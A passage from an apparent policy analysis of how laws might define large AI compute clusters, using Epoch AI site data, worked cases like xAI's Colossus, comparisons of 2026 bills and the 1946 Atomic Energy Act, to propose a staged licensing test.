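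The second and third lines show the same count because reaching 10^20 operations per second at 16 bits takes about 101,000 H100s, and no tracked site fell between the two thresholds. The 16-bit count assumes that chips run twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16. That is roughly true of most chips in use in mid-2026 but not of Nvidia's Rubin, which runs more than four times as fast at 8 bits. Later counts will need to account for the type of chip at each site.

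For most sites, Epoch AI expects the true computing capacity to be within a factor of 1.5 of its estimate 80% of the time. With errors that large, seven of the 25 sites above the 16-bit line could fall below it and five others could rise above it, so the count for tracked sites could be anywhere from 18 to 30. For the 100 MW line, an error factor of 1.4 gives a range of 40 to 56.

Some estimates have already changed by more than that. In June, Epoch AI put Alibaba's Zhangbei site in China at about 130,000 H100-equivalents. By September the estimate was 32,000, according to Globaia (2026), which republishes Epoch AI's data. The new figure assumes the site uses Nvidia's H20, a slower chip made for the Chinese market. Using the September estimate, the June count falls from 25 to 24.

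These totals are also minimums, because the data leave out much of the world's hardware. *GPU Clusters* (Pilz, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) estimated that its database of more than 500 clusters covered 10% to 20% of world capacity in March 2025. The newer data on individual sites covered an estimated 26% at the end of March 2026 and, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, 44% by September.

The number of chips that Epoch AI has not located limits how many large sites it could have missed. At the end of March 2026, it had located 5.2 million of the 20.2 million H100-equivalents sold. The other 15 million could have filled at most about 150 sites of 101,000 each, in addition to the 15 tracked sites then above the 16-bit line. The real number of missed sites that large was probably far lower, since many chips are in smaller sites and Epoch AI looked for the largest ones first.

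The 8-bit count is probably the least complete. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) mainly includes sites expected to reach about 100 MW, with a lower limit outside the United States, but a site with recent chips can pass the 8-bit line with less than half of 100 MW. The 100 MW count is also incomplete because it includes only AI data centers, while a law based on power alone would also cover conventional ones.

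Four companies owned 18 of the 25 sites above the 16-bit line in June. Google had seven, Meta and Microsoft had four each, and Amazon had three. A licensing authority would deal with about ten owners but would have to inspect all 25 sites.

### Growth since the order

The largest site in Epoch AI's data when President Biden signed the order was Microsoft's Project Osmium, at an estimated 95 MW. Reaching the order's threshold of 10^20 operations per second at 16 bits would have taken about 147 MW of H100-based IT equipment, so no tracked site could have reached it. At 8 bits, Osmium could have reached the threshold only if H100 servers had used more than three-quarters of its power. According to State of AI's *Compute Index*, Microsoft's Eagle supercomputer, from the same period, had 14,400 H100s, about a seventh of the number needed at 16 bits. Epoch AI concentrates on sites that opened in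 2024 or later, so it may have missed an older one.

The order's threshold therefore seems to have been above every operating site in 2023. In September 2024, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) estimated that up to 15 companies exceeded its thresholds, only Google and xAI had tracked sites above the 8-bit line. The number above the 16-bit line rose from three in June 2025 to 11 at the end of the year and 25 in June 2026.

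Over the same period, the largest site's computing capacity grew 3.3-fold a year, doubling about every seven months. When Epoch AI varied its estimates at random to allow for errors, annual growth ranged from 2.3-fold to 5.1-fold. The record for IT power doubled more slowly, about every ten months, because newer chips do more computing per watt.

The number of sites above a fixed threshold can keep rising even if the largest site gets no larger. In June, Epoch AI expected no site to be much larger than xAI's Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. But Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, and those chips will bring many smaller sites up to the threshold.

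### Where power and computing capacity disagree

A site with four times the power of another can have less computing capacity. Globaia's copy of the data lists a site in Norway where the cloud company CoreWeave has an estimated 20,096 Nvidia B200s. The site uses 42 MW and has about 50,800 H100-equivalents, just enough to pass 10^20 operations per second at 8 bits. Alibaba's Zhangbei site has 169 MW but falls below that threshold. A 100 MW threshold would cover Zhangbei and leave out the Norwegian site, even though it could train a given model faster than Zhangbei could.

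Zhangbei, with an estimated 213,000 H20s, also exceeds a threshold of 100,000 chips. It falls below a threshold of 100,000 H100-equivalents because each H20 has only about 15% of an H100's computing speed.

Google's Papillion site in Nebraska shows the same problem with older hardware. It has an estimated 237 MW, more than twice the 100 MW threshold, but only 80,000 H100-equivalents. It meets the threshold of 10^20 operations per second only if capacity is measured at 8-bit rather than 16-bit precision. For a law about training ability, computing capacity ranks sites better than power does in all three cases.

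### Seven cases under each definition

The table applies five definitions to four real sites, one pair of real sites and two invented sites. The computing tests use 16-bit precision unless a cell lists a different one, and the power tests use IT power. Clusters built for training are assumed to have links faster than 300 Gbit/s, which is fast enough to pass both network tests.

| Case | 2023 order | 2024 redraft | 100 MW | 1 GW | 100,000 H100-equivalents | Should the law cover it? |
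|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI's first Colossus, September 2024: 100,000 H100s, est. 139 MW | Just misses; yes at 8 bits | Just misses; yes at 8 bits | Yes | No | Yes, exactly on the line | Yes |
| Colossus 2, September 2026: est. 946 MW | Yes | Yes | Yes | No; yes by facility power | Yes | Yes |
| Invented campus: four linked buildings with 30,000 H100s each, about 174 MW in all | Only if the campus is one "datacenter" | Yes | Only as a campus | No | Only as a campus | Yes, as one site |
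| Microsoft's Atlanta and Wisconsin sites, if used for one run: est. 636 and 369 MW | Yes, as two clusters | Yes, probably as one | Yes, each | Only if added together | Yes, each | Yes, together |
| Invented serving site: 150,000 H100s, one 25 Gbit/s link per server, about 218 MW | No | No | Yes | No | Yes | Probably not while the links stay slow |
| JUPITER, a European scientific supercomputer: 23,536 accelerators, about 34 MW at the H100's rate | No | No | No | No | No | No |
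| Conventional data center of 319 MW | No | No | Yes | No | No | No |

California's bill would have classified these cases in nearly the same way as the redraft. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, with its limit of 16 H100-equivalents, would cover every case except the conventional data center.

#### The first Colossus

xAI built the first Colossus in Memphis, Tennessee, and Epoch AI now lists its owner as SpaceXAI. Its 100,000 H100s had a combined peak of 9.89 × 10^19 operations per second at 16 bits, 1% short of the order's threshold. By Nvidia's rounded data sheet, the total was exactly 10^20. That would satisfy California's "at least 10^20" but not the redraft's "greater than 10^20". At 8 bits, Colossus had almost twice the required capacity.

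The disagreement arises mainly because the order did not specify a precision. A law meant to reach sites able to train the largest models should have covered Colossus, the largest tracked site in the world at the time. At 40% of its 16-bit peak, Colossus could have completed 10^26 operations in about a month. Companies tend to build clusters in round numbers of chips, so a threshold of almost exactly 100,000 H100s makes this kind of dispute likely.

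A test based on contracted grid capacity would have missed Colossus by a wide margin. Latitude Media's *How xAI set the tone for speed to power in 2025* reports that the site opened with an 8 MW grid connection and about a dozen gas turbines. Epoch AI estimates that it grew from 25,000 H100s on August 11 to 100,000 on September 2, although the dates are uncertain by up to a few months. A government that waited for quarterly reports on finished clusters might have learned of the site only after it was complete.

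#### Colossus 2

In September 2026, Colossus 2 passed every test except the one for 1 GW of IT power. It had 946 MW of IT power, which implies a facility power of about 1,320 MW under Epoch AI's usual allowance of 40% for cooling and other overhead. A 1 GW threshold would therefore have covered the site only if it applied to facility power.

The sites each definition catches also changed over time. Epoch AI's latest estimate for Colossus 2 is 1,246 MW of IT power and computing capacity equal to about 1.5 million H100s, nearly 15 times the order's threshold at 16-bit precision. The only other site above 1 GW of IT power is Amazon's New Carlisle site in Indiana, which Anthropic uses, at an estimated 1,037 MW. Both are close enough to 1 GW that their owners could dispute an outside estimate, so a regulator would need the owners' equipment records.

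Any law about the largest training sites should cover Colossus 2. The 1 GW test would have missed it in September, despite its training capability, because of where the threshold was set and because it counts only IT power.

#### A campus of smaller buildings

Each building in the hypothetical campus has a peak of about 3 × 10^19 operations per second at 16 bits, or 6 × 10^19 at 8 bits. At either precision, the four buildings exceed the threshold only when counted together. Under the order, the campus is therefore covered only if the four buildings count as a "single datacenter". The redraft counts them together because fast links join them. This is the better result, since the campus can train a model as one machine.

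Dividing a campus by chip ownership can have the same effect as dividing it by building. In June, Epoch AI listed the chips at Lake Mariner in New York State as one site with about 110,000 H100-equivalents. By September, it listed them as two sites with different chip owners and an estimated 58 and 42 MW. Together the two had exactly 100 MW as of the end of May, but neither came close to that threshold alone.

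Whether the two parts should count as one cluster depends on whether their owners could use them together. For training purposes, two companies that share only a landlord have two clusters, while a developer that rents both parts and links them has one, no matter who owns the chips.

The choice of boundary also affects the count when a company has several sites near each other. Epoch AI lists three Google sites around Columbus, Ohio, and another three at Omaha, Papillion and Council Bluffs. If a law counted each group as one site, the number of tracked sites above 100 MW would fall from 46 to 42. The Columbus group would have an estimated 893 MW of IT power, or more than 1 GW of facility power if overhead added 20%.

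#### Two distant sites and one training run

Microsoft's Atlanta and Wisconsin sites each pass the order's threshold and the 100 MW line, so a reporting law using either would cover both sites. At 1 GW, a law would cover them only if it counted them as one cluster. Together they had an estimated 1,005 MW in September 2026, only 0.5% over the line.

If Microsoft used the two sites for a single training run, the redraft's network test would fit the aim better than the order's location test, because it would probably count them as one cluster. Their combined capacity of about 1.2 million H100-equivalents would rank second to Colossus 2 among the sites Epoch AI tracks. If Microsoft used them for unrelated work, the reason to count them together would be that it could later use both for one run.

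#### Many chips on slow links

The hypothetical serving site has 50% more chips than the first Colossus, but it fails the order's network test because its servers connect at 25 Gbit/s. Definitions based on power or chip count don't include network speed. Pilz and colleagues note that some real clusters lack the network needed for the most demanding AI work, so broadly similar sites exist.

Slow links would seriously hamper training. One copy of a trillion-parameter model might occupy 64 H100 servers. In the usual exchange of gradients, each server would send about 500 gigabits, which takes 20 seconds at 25 Gbit/s. If the chips computed for six seconds between exchanges and then waited, they would be idle more than three-quarters of the time. Traffic within each copy would add further delay. Methods that exchange data less often could avoid much of this delay, but nobody has publicly shown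 that they work at this scale.

Exempting the site with slow links therefore fits the aim for now, provided the exemption depends on the links rather than on how the owner uses the chips. The owner would have to install new network equipment before training a large model, and a law could require notice of that installation. For a serving site with fast links, California's "can be used for training" is safer than the order's "for training AI", which might have exempted such a site.

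#### A government supercomputer

JUPITER, at Germany's Jülich research center, has 23,536 GH200s according to State of AI, each containing an H100-family accelerator. Their combined peak is about 2.3 × 10^19 operations per second at 16 bits. Even at 8 bits with sparsity, the peak would be 9.3 × 10^19, so the machine falls short of the order's threshold under every interpretation relevant to AI.

The older export-control definition of a "supercomputer" gives the opposite result. It counts 64-bit operations, so a law that borrowed it would cover scientific machines well before it covered the largest AI sites. JUPITER, for example, has about eight times the capacity the definition requires, even without counting its faster matrix units.

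JUPITER could still complete 10^26 operations in about four months at 40% of its 16-bit peak if it ran nothing else. But Colossus 2 now has roughly 60 times JUPITER's capacity, so leaving JUPITER out fits a law about the largest models. Leaving out El Capitan, the largest known public AI supercomputer in May 2025, made sense for the same reason. Pilz and colleagues found that it had less than a quarter of Colossus's performance. That is under 50,000 H100-equivalents, slightly below the order's threshold even at 8 bits.

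#### A data center without AI chips

Meta's Prometheus site in Ohio began as a conventional data center in 2017. According to GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026), Meta converted it to AI in early 2025 and planned to raise its power from 319 MW to more than 1,360 MW. A conventional 319 MW site meets a 100 MW threshold that counts all computers. To reach 10^20 operations per second, however, its equipment would need to do nearly half as many operations per watt as an H100 cluster does at 16 bits, which is very unlikely for ordinary processors of that period.

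The power test gives the wrong answer here because it has no clause about AI hardware. Executive Order 14318, the 2025 order on faster data center permits, has such a clause but covers only "new load." If an owner replaced 150 MW of conventional servers with AI chips and drew no more power than before, the site would have no new load. By June 2026, Prometheus had an estimated 760,000 H100-equivalents, more than any other tracked site. A licensing law would need to apply when AI chips arrive at an existing building as well as when construction begins.

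## Drawing the line for state ownership or licensing of the largest sites

If an ownership rule covers too many sites, the government takes more property than it needs to and has to pay for it, whereas an overly broad reporting rule only gives owners some unnecessary paperwork. Reaching the order's threshold of 10^20 operations per second would take 101,000 H100s, which would cost about $3.2 billion at 2025 prices. A data center to hold them would add about $1.6 billion, at the rate in Epoch AI's study of linked sites.

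A reporting rule that misses a site also leaves the government without some information until it corrects the rule, but if a licensing rule misses one, a company may meanwhile train a very powerful model without the conditions the law was supposed to impose. A government that can require reports, require licenses and take ownership should therefore set its reporting line low and its ownership line high, and use licensing for the sites in between.

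The purpose also determines what to measure. The Office of Senator Mark Warner (2026) proposed requiring data center developers to disclose their energy and water needs, and to meet efficiency standards if they want to keep certain tax benefits. Megawatts are the right measure for that proposal, because a site strains the local grid whether or not it contains AI chips.

### Existing proposals and their cutoffs

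Some writers want the government to own AI companies. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026), Ackerman argues that oligarchs should not control a technology he calls a weapon of mass destruction. Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism Wants To Nationalize* (2026) criticizes Republicans for giving the federal government ownership stakes in private companies. In R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Adam Thierer objects that every major technological revolution produces calls for central control or public ownership.

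Nationalizing a company does not require defining a cluster, but it is a poor way to acquire the largest sites. The government would get everything the company owned, however small, but not the sites the company rented. If the government nationalized Anthropic, for example, Amazon would still own the New Carlisle site that Anthropic uses.

Other proposals would license or cap computing capacity. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) would let companies accumulate very large concentrations of chips only if they submitted to oversight. Its threshold of 10^26 operations applies to training runs and would rise over time so that it affected only a few systems. *Keep the Future Human*, which sets out Aguirre's proposal, describes chips that connect only to other chips on an approved list, which would cap cluster size. *An international treaty to implement a global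 compute cap*, a draft that Andrea Miotti co-wrote, would ban developing AI systems above a set level.

In March 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). It would halt building and upgrading AI data centers until Congress passed laws on AI safety, jobs and the effects of data centers on their neighbors.

| Proposal | What the government would do | Cutoff |
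|---|---|---|
| Ackerman | Nationalize AI companies | Applies to companies, not sites |
| *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* | Require oversight of large concentrations of chips | 10^26 operations, for training runs |
| Aguirre, as listed in *How to Catch a GPU* | Regulate, then prohibit | 10^18 and 10^20 operations per second |
| *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* | Allow only in monitored facilities | More than 16 H100-equivalents |
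| U.S. Senate moratorium bill | Stop construction and upgrades | 20 MW with AI-type equipment, or any site used for AI "at scale" |

None of these proposals would have the government own a site because of its size. Their hardware thresholds are all for caps, licenses and bans, and most are low because they are meant to prevent dangerous training anywhere. A government that wants to cover only the largest sites needs to set its threshold differently.

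### Clusters in the bills before Congress

Of these 2026 bills, the moratorium bill comes closest to defining a cluster. It defines an "artificial intelligence data center" as buildings and equipment on a single site or on "contiguous, adjacent, or otherwise connected sites" under common ownership or control. A site qualifies if it develops or runs AI models at scale. It also qualifies if its maximum power exceeds 20 MW and it either has liquid cooling or can deliver at least 20 kW to a single rack.

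Twenty megawatts is enough for about 14,000 H100s. The rack test helps to exclude conventional data centers, although a rack of two DGX H100 servers barely meets it, at 20.4 kilowatts. The bill has no test of computing capacity or network speed. That suits a ban on construction, which officials have to apply before anyone installs the chips. The bill gives no number for "at scale", and "otherwise connected" could refer to a fiber cable, a private road or a shared substation.

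Other bills regulate models and their developers. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), sponsored by Representative Jay Obernolte, defines 22 terms, but not "cluster" or "data center". It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. Its strictest duties apply to developers that, over three years, had revenues above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development.

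A bipartisan House draft, the Great American AI Act, also uses a revenue threshold for developers, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Senator Warner's Secure AI Act defines frontier models by what they can do, according to the law firm King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026).

The U.S. Senate's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024), introduced by Senator Mitt Romney in the last Congress, used a definition much like the executive order's. It defined a "covered data center" as physically co-located machines with a capacity of 10^20 operations per second, "including those connected" at over 100 Gbit/s. Because the word "including" makes the network speed only an example, machines with slower links would also have counted.

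The owner of such a site would have had to report only its location and the owner's name. But failure to comply could have cost the owner up to $1 million a day, so even a light reporting duty can require a precise definition of the sites it covers.

### The 1946 test for nuclear plants

The United States has once before put a class of facilities under government ownership because of what they could produce. Section 4(c) of the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* made the new Atomic Energy Commission the "exclusive owner" of all facilities for producing fissionable material, chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium. A facility was exempt only if it was useful for research and its "potential production rate" was too low to yield enough material for an atomic weapon "within a reasonable period of time".

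The test depended on what a plant could produce, so an owner couldn't escape it by running the plant slowly. It gave no figure for how much material was enough or how long was reasonable, and left both to "the opinion of the Commission". A small plant was exempt only if it had a research use.

Congress used less drastic controls elsewhere in the same statute. Companies needed a license to build or acquire production equipment, or to transfer uranium ore once they had mined it. The Commission could require reports from anyone who held or handled the ore. It could not require licenses or reports for quantities it considered "unimportant", or reports that would discourage prospecting.

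The Commission owned the plants but could hire contractors to run them, provided the contractors submitted reports, allowed frequent inspections and didn't subcontract without permission.

Congress later loosened the ownership rule. The version in the U.S. Code (2010) keeps the production-rate test almost word for word but adds an exception for facilities the Commission has licensed. This let the government allow private ownership while keeping control.

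### From production rate to computing rate

A cluster's computing rate resembles a plant's production rate, because either one multiplied by time gives a total. The capacity needed for a training run of a given size is

capacity = total operations ÷ (share of peak achieved × time in seconds).

The table assumes that a cluster achieves 40% of its peak performance. It gives the capacity in operations per second, followed by the number of H100s with that capacity at 16-bit precision.

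| Size of training run | Finished in 90 days | Finished in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10^26 operations | 3.2 × 10^19 (33,000 H100s) | 7.9 × 10^18 (8,000) |
| 10^27 operations | 3.2 × 10^20 (325,000) | 7.9 × 10^19 (80,000) |
| 10^28 operations | 3.2 × 10^21 (3.3 million) | 7.9 × 10^20 (800,000) |

Colossus 2, at about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, could complete 10^27 operations in about three weeks and 10^28 in six or seven months. A government that chose the middle row and 90 days would easily cover it. But extending the "reasonable period" from 90 days to a year cuts the capacity threshold to a quarter, so a licensing statute should specify both the size of the run and the time. Congress could leave the equivalent decisions to the Commission in 1946 because they affected few private owners.

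The parallel fails in several places, most seriously because nobody has established how much computation is dangerous. Physicists can calculate the minimum amount of plutonium a bomb needs. But even MIRI, which wants very strict limits, acknowledges in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that "nobody knows" what scale of training would produce particularly dangerous abilities. Better training methods also keep reducing the computation needed for a given ability. A government can use the table to identify which sites could finish a run of 10^27 operations, but not to determine whether 10^27 is the right number.

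AI chips also have many ordinary uses. A site with 325,000 H100s may be running chatbots, office software and scientific models for millions of people, whereas a plutonium plant in 1946 had no commercial customers. If the government took the site, it would have to keep serving those users or compensate them. This is a strong reason to prefer a license, which can set conditions for large training runs without restricting the rest of the business.

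The government already owned most of the nuclear plants because it had built them for the wartime bomb project. The 1946 act largely transferred them from the army to the Commission. Private companies own the largest AI sites, so the government would have to buy them.

Congress included a second safeguard that a law about computing sites would lack. All fissionable material became government property, including what exempt laboratories produced, and the Commission could not give any applicant enough to make a weapon, so the operators of several small plants couldn't combine their output to make a bomb. But a developer whose cluster falls below the site rule's threshold keeps the model it trains, and can move a partly trained model to another cluster to continue. A rule about sites therefore needs a companion rule about training runs, such as the threshold of 10^26 operations in the U.S. House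 of Representatives bill, which counts the original training and later modifications together.

### Fixed and moving thresholds

In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) estimated how many models different thresholds would cover. They projected that the total computation used for AI would grow about fourfold a year, then divided it among models of different sizes in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023. They ran the calculation 1,000 times with different assumptions and reported the range containing 90% of the results.

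They expected 45 to 148 models to have been trained with more than 10^26 operations by the end of 2028. A relative threshold, covering models within a factor of ten of the largest so far, would include 6 to 35 new models each year. The first range is cumulative and the second is annual, so to make them comparable, the middle column below gives the yearly increase in the median forecast.

| Year | New models above 10^26 operations | New models within a factor of ten of the largest |
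|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 17 | 15 |
| 2027 | 23 | 16 |
| 2028 | 34 | 15 |

The two thresholds would cover similar numbers of new models in 2026, but by 2028 the fixed one would cover about twice as many. These figures are probably too low, because the data include only models notable in some way. They are also for models rather than sites, although the number of tracked sites above the order's fixed threshold has grown even faster.

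Kumar and Manning note that regulators may like a steady number of cases, but that the better type of threshold depends on the source of the risk. If a certain amount of computation is dangerous in itself, the threshold should not rise just because someone builds a larger machine. If the concern is that a few owners are far ahead of everyone else, a relative threshold fits better. A law about the largest sites mainly addresses the second concern.

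A rule covering sites within a factor of ten of the largest would have applied to clusters above 10,000 H100s in September 2024, when xAI's first Colossus was the largest tracked site. Colossus 2 would raise the threshold to about 150,000 H100-equivalents by late 2026. An owner with 50,000 H100s would have needed a license at the start of that period but not at the end.

Under the rule, a company could also exempt nearly all its competitors from licensing by opening a site ten times as large as Colossus 2. And because there is always a largest site, a purely relative ownership rule would require the government to own at least one site even if every site in the country were harmless.

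US congressman John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, has proposed a relative threshold that avoids the first of these problems. In an August 2025 letter to the Secretary of Commerce, he called for a "rolling technical threshold" on chip exports to China (House Select Committee on the CCP, 2025). Under it, US companies could sell China chips no more than marginally better than the best that China could produce itself in commercial quantities. The government would reset the threshold using an annual intelligence assessment.

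Moolenaar rejected a threshold based on the best American chips because every American advance would then entitle China to a better chip. The companies regulated by his rule don't control the reference point he uses. A cluster law can't copy this approach directly, because the largest AI site belongs to a company the law would regulate. The law could instead use the average capacity of the ten largest sites on a fixed date, which no single owner could easily change.

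The best threshold is probably a fixed number that the government resets each year by a published formula. Owners would know the number in advance, and it would still follow the industry's growth. A statutory minimum would prevent the threshold from falling so low that it covers sites with little ability to train a leading model.

### Changing the threshold

The bills differ on who may change a threshold and in which direction. The U.S. House bill would let an Under Secretary of Commerce raise its thresholds but not lower them. The official would have to review them at least every two years, and changes would take effect no sooner than 180 days after publication. The official would also have to consider improvements in training methods, but these are a reason to lower a threshold, which the bill would not allow.

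Romney's U.S. Senate bill would have had the Secretary of Commerce send Congress recommended changes to the bill's definition of a model every two years, but it included no such review of its 10^20 threshold for data centers.

Under MIRI's draft treaty, the head of the technical body could change the permitted cluster size immediately in an emergency. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the treaty's executive council, initially the United States and China, approved it.

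Emergency powers make sense in a treaty to prevent superintelligence, but a sudden change to the threshold would be hard to justify if it transferred a company's property to the state. An agency could raise an ownership threshold by ordinary regulation, since that would only release owners from the requirement. Lowering it should require a new statute. For licensing, the agency could move the threshold either way, provided that owners had enough notice.

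The notice developers need depends on how long sites take to build. A developer may have planned a site for years before construction, so 180 days could be too short for a site already under way. The law could judge each new site by the threshold in force when its owner applied to build it, but only for the chips in that application. Without that limit, the owner could fill an exempt building with much faster chips several years later.

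A site can also cross the threshold by growing. The owner should need a license before installing the chips that would push the site past the threshold, because a license issued after the first large training run is too late. The U.S. House of Representatives bill gives a developer 90 days after it first qualifies. That is reasonable for writing a safety plan but too long for licensing a site, since the first Colossus quadrupled in size in about three weeks.

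Sites near the threshold should not move in and out of the law's coverage every time some chips fail. A licensing law could prevent this by setting a lower threshold for exit than for entry. For example, a license could end only after a site had stayed below 80% of the entry threshold for a year. If the entry threshold were 325,000 H100-equivalents, the site would have to stay below 260,000.

A site that the government already owns is harder to release. One possible solution is to follow the later nuclear law, whose exception allows private ownership of a licensed facility. A government could sell a computing site that no longer ranked among the largest and require the buyer to hold a license while the site remained above the licensing threshold.

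### A staged test

A law could use electrical power to find sites, a list of chips to measure their size, and common control and network connections to decide which sites to count together, because no single measure does all three well. The example here sets the licensing threshold at 325,000 H100-equivalents, or about 5.1 billion in total processing performance (TPP). That is enough to complete 10^27 operations in 90 days.

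The first step is to screen sites by power. By Nvidia's figures, one Rubin accelerator has a TPP of about 140,000, almost nine times the H100's, so 37,000 Rubins reach the threshold. A site with that many needs about 92 MW. A 75 MW screen leaves some margin, and Texas already uses that cutoff for large new grid connections. The law could add the moratorium bill's test for dense racks or liquid cooling, so that most conventional data centers would not have to file.

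An owner above the screening threshold then submits an inventory of its AI chips, including planned deliveries. The regulator checks the inventory, multiplies the number of each chip type by its TPP, and adds the results. Only this total determines whether the owner needs a license.

The final stage decides whose chips to add together. Suppose one parent company has three subsidiaries:

| Site | Rubin accelerators | Power | TPP |
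|---|---|---|---|
| A | 16,000 | 40 MW | 2.2 billion |
| B, on land adjoining A | 16,000 | 40 MW | 2.2 billion |
| C, 200 kilometers away | 8,000 | 20 MW | 1.1 billion |

Each site is below the power screen, so the regulator must apply the common-control rule from the start. A and B together use 80 MW and exceed the screen, but their TPP of about 4.5 billion is below the licensing threshold. Adding C brings the total TPP to 5.6 billion, so the company needs a license.

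C should count if its total connection to the others is fast enough, such as 1 terabit per second. But the owner could remove a cable to get below the limit, and low-communication training works over much slower links. The law should also count C if the company has used it with A or B to train a single model in the past year, or plans to. The owner would have to disclose C when it filed for the other two, because C alone is too small for the power screen to detect.

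If A's servers had only slow links, the owner could apply to exclude them until it upgraded the network.

State ownership would need a much higher threshold than licensing, and a separate decision. If the threshold were 10^28 operations in 90 days, a site would need about 3.3 million H100-equivalents to reach it, more than twice the capacity of Colossus 2. Even above that size, the government should have to show that license conditions would not be enough and give the owner a hearing, because a site's capacity is too weak as evidence of danger to justify taking it automatically.

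### Splitting, legal certainty and cost

Companies can divide their ownership more cheaply than their hardware, so a law needs to define control carefully. The U.S. Senate moratorium bill includes any entity that controls the owner, is controlled by it, or shares a controlling parent with it. The U.S. House of Representatives bill also counts affiliates together, but it defines each kind of affiliate as one connected "through an intermediary". Read literally, this wording could omit a subsidiary that the parent controls directly. A cluster law should cover direct control, indirect control, and long leases.

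Three unrelated companies could still each keep 110,000 H100s and agree to train one model together. The law could treat such an agreement as common control for as long as it lasted. It could also ignore any sale or transfer made mainly to stay below the threshold, and keep counting chips that an owner moved to a related company in the previous year.

An owner who genuinely sells half a site to an independent company can no longer decide to use the whole site for one training run. The sale avoids the license, but it also breaks up the concentration of computing power that the law was meant to control.

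In a letter to the Commerce Department, Moolenaar warned of "death by a thousand sub‑threshold chips" and proposed limiting China's total computing power to 10% of that of the United States, in addition to the limit on each chip. A domestic law could add a similar safeguard by requiring a report from any owner whose combined AI capacity exceeded the licensing threshold, even if its sites were too far apart or too poorly connected to count as one cluster. The regulator would then know which owners could assemble a large cluster later.

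These rules create more uncertainty than a single number would for owners near the threshold with several linked sites. For most other owners, the inventory will settle whether they are covered. The regulator could give the remaining cases a binding answer before construction, which would hold as long as the owner built what it had described. A single number can also be uncertain, as the order's 10^20 was because the order didn't specify a precision.

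Licensing costs the government relatively little, because it needs inspectors and engineers for a few dozen sites at most. Ownership costs far more, since a site with 325,000 H100s would cost about $15 billion at the prices used earlier. State and local governments might also lose property tax, as they did when the Atomic Energy Commission acquired land. Congress exempted the Commission from those taxes but allowed it to make payments to the places affected.

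To keep owning the largest sites, the government would also have to replace their chips or buy newer sites every few years. Plutonium remains usable in weapons for decades, but the largest site's computing capacity has been growing about 3.3-fold a year. At that rate, two years after the government bought the country's largest site, that site would have less than a tenth of the capacity of the new largest one. A licensing authority could apply the same rules to each new site without buying any.
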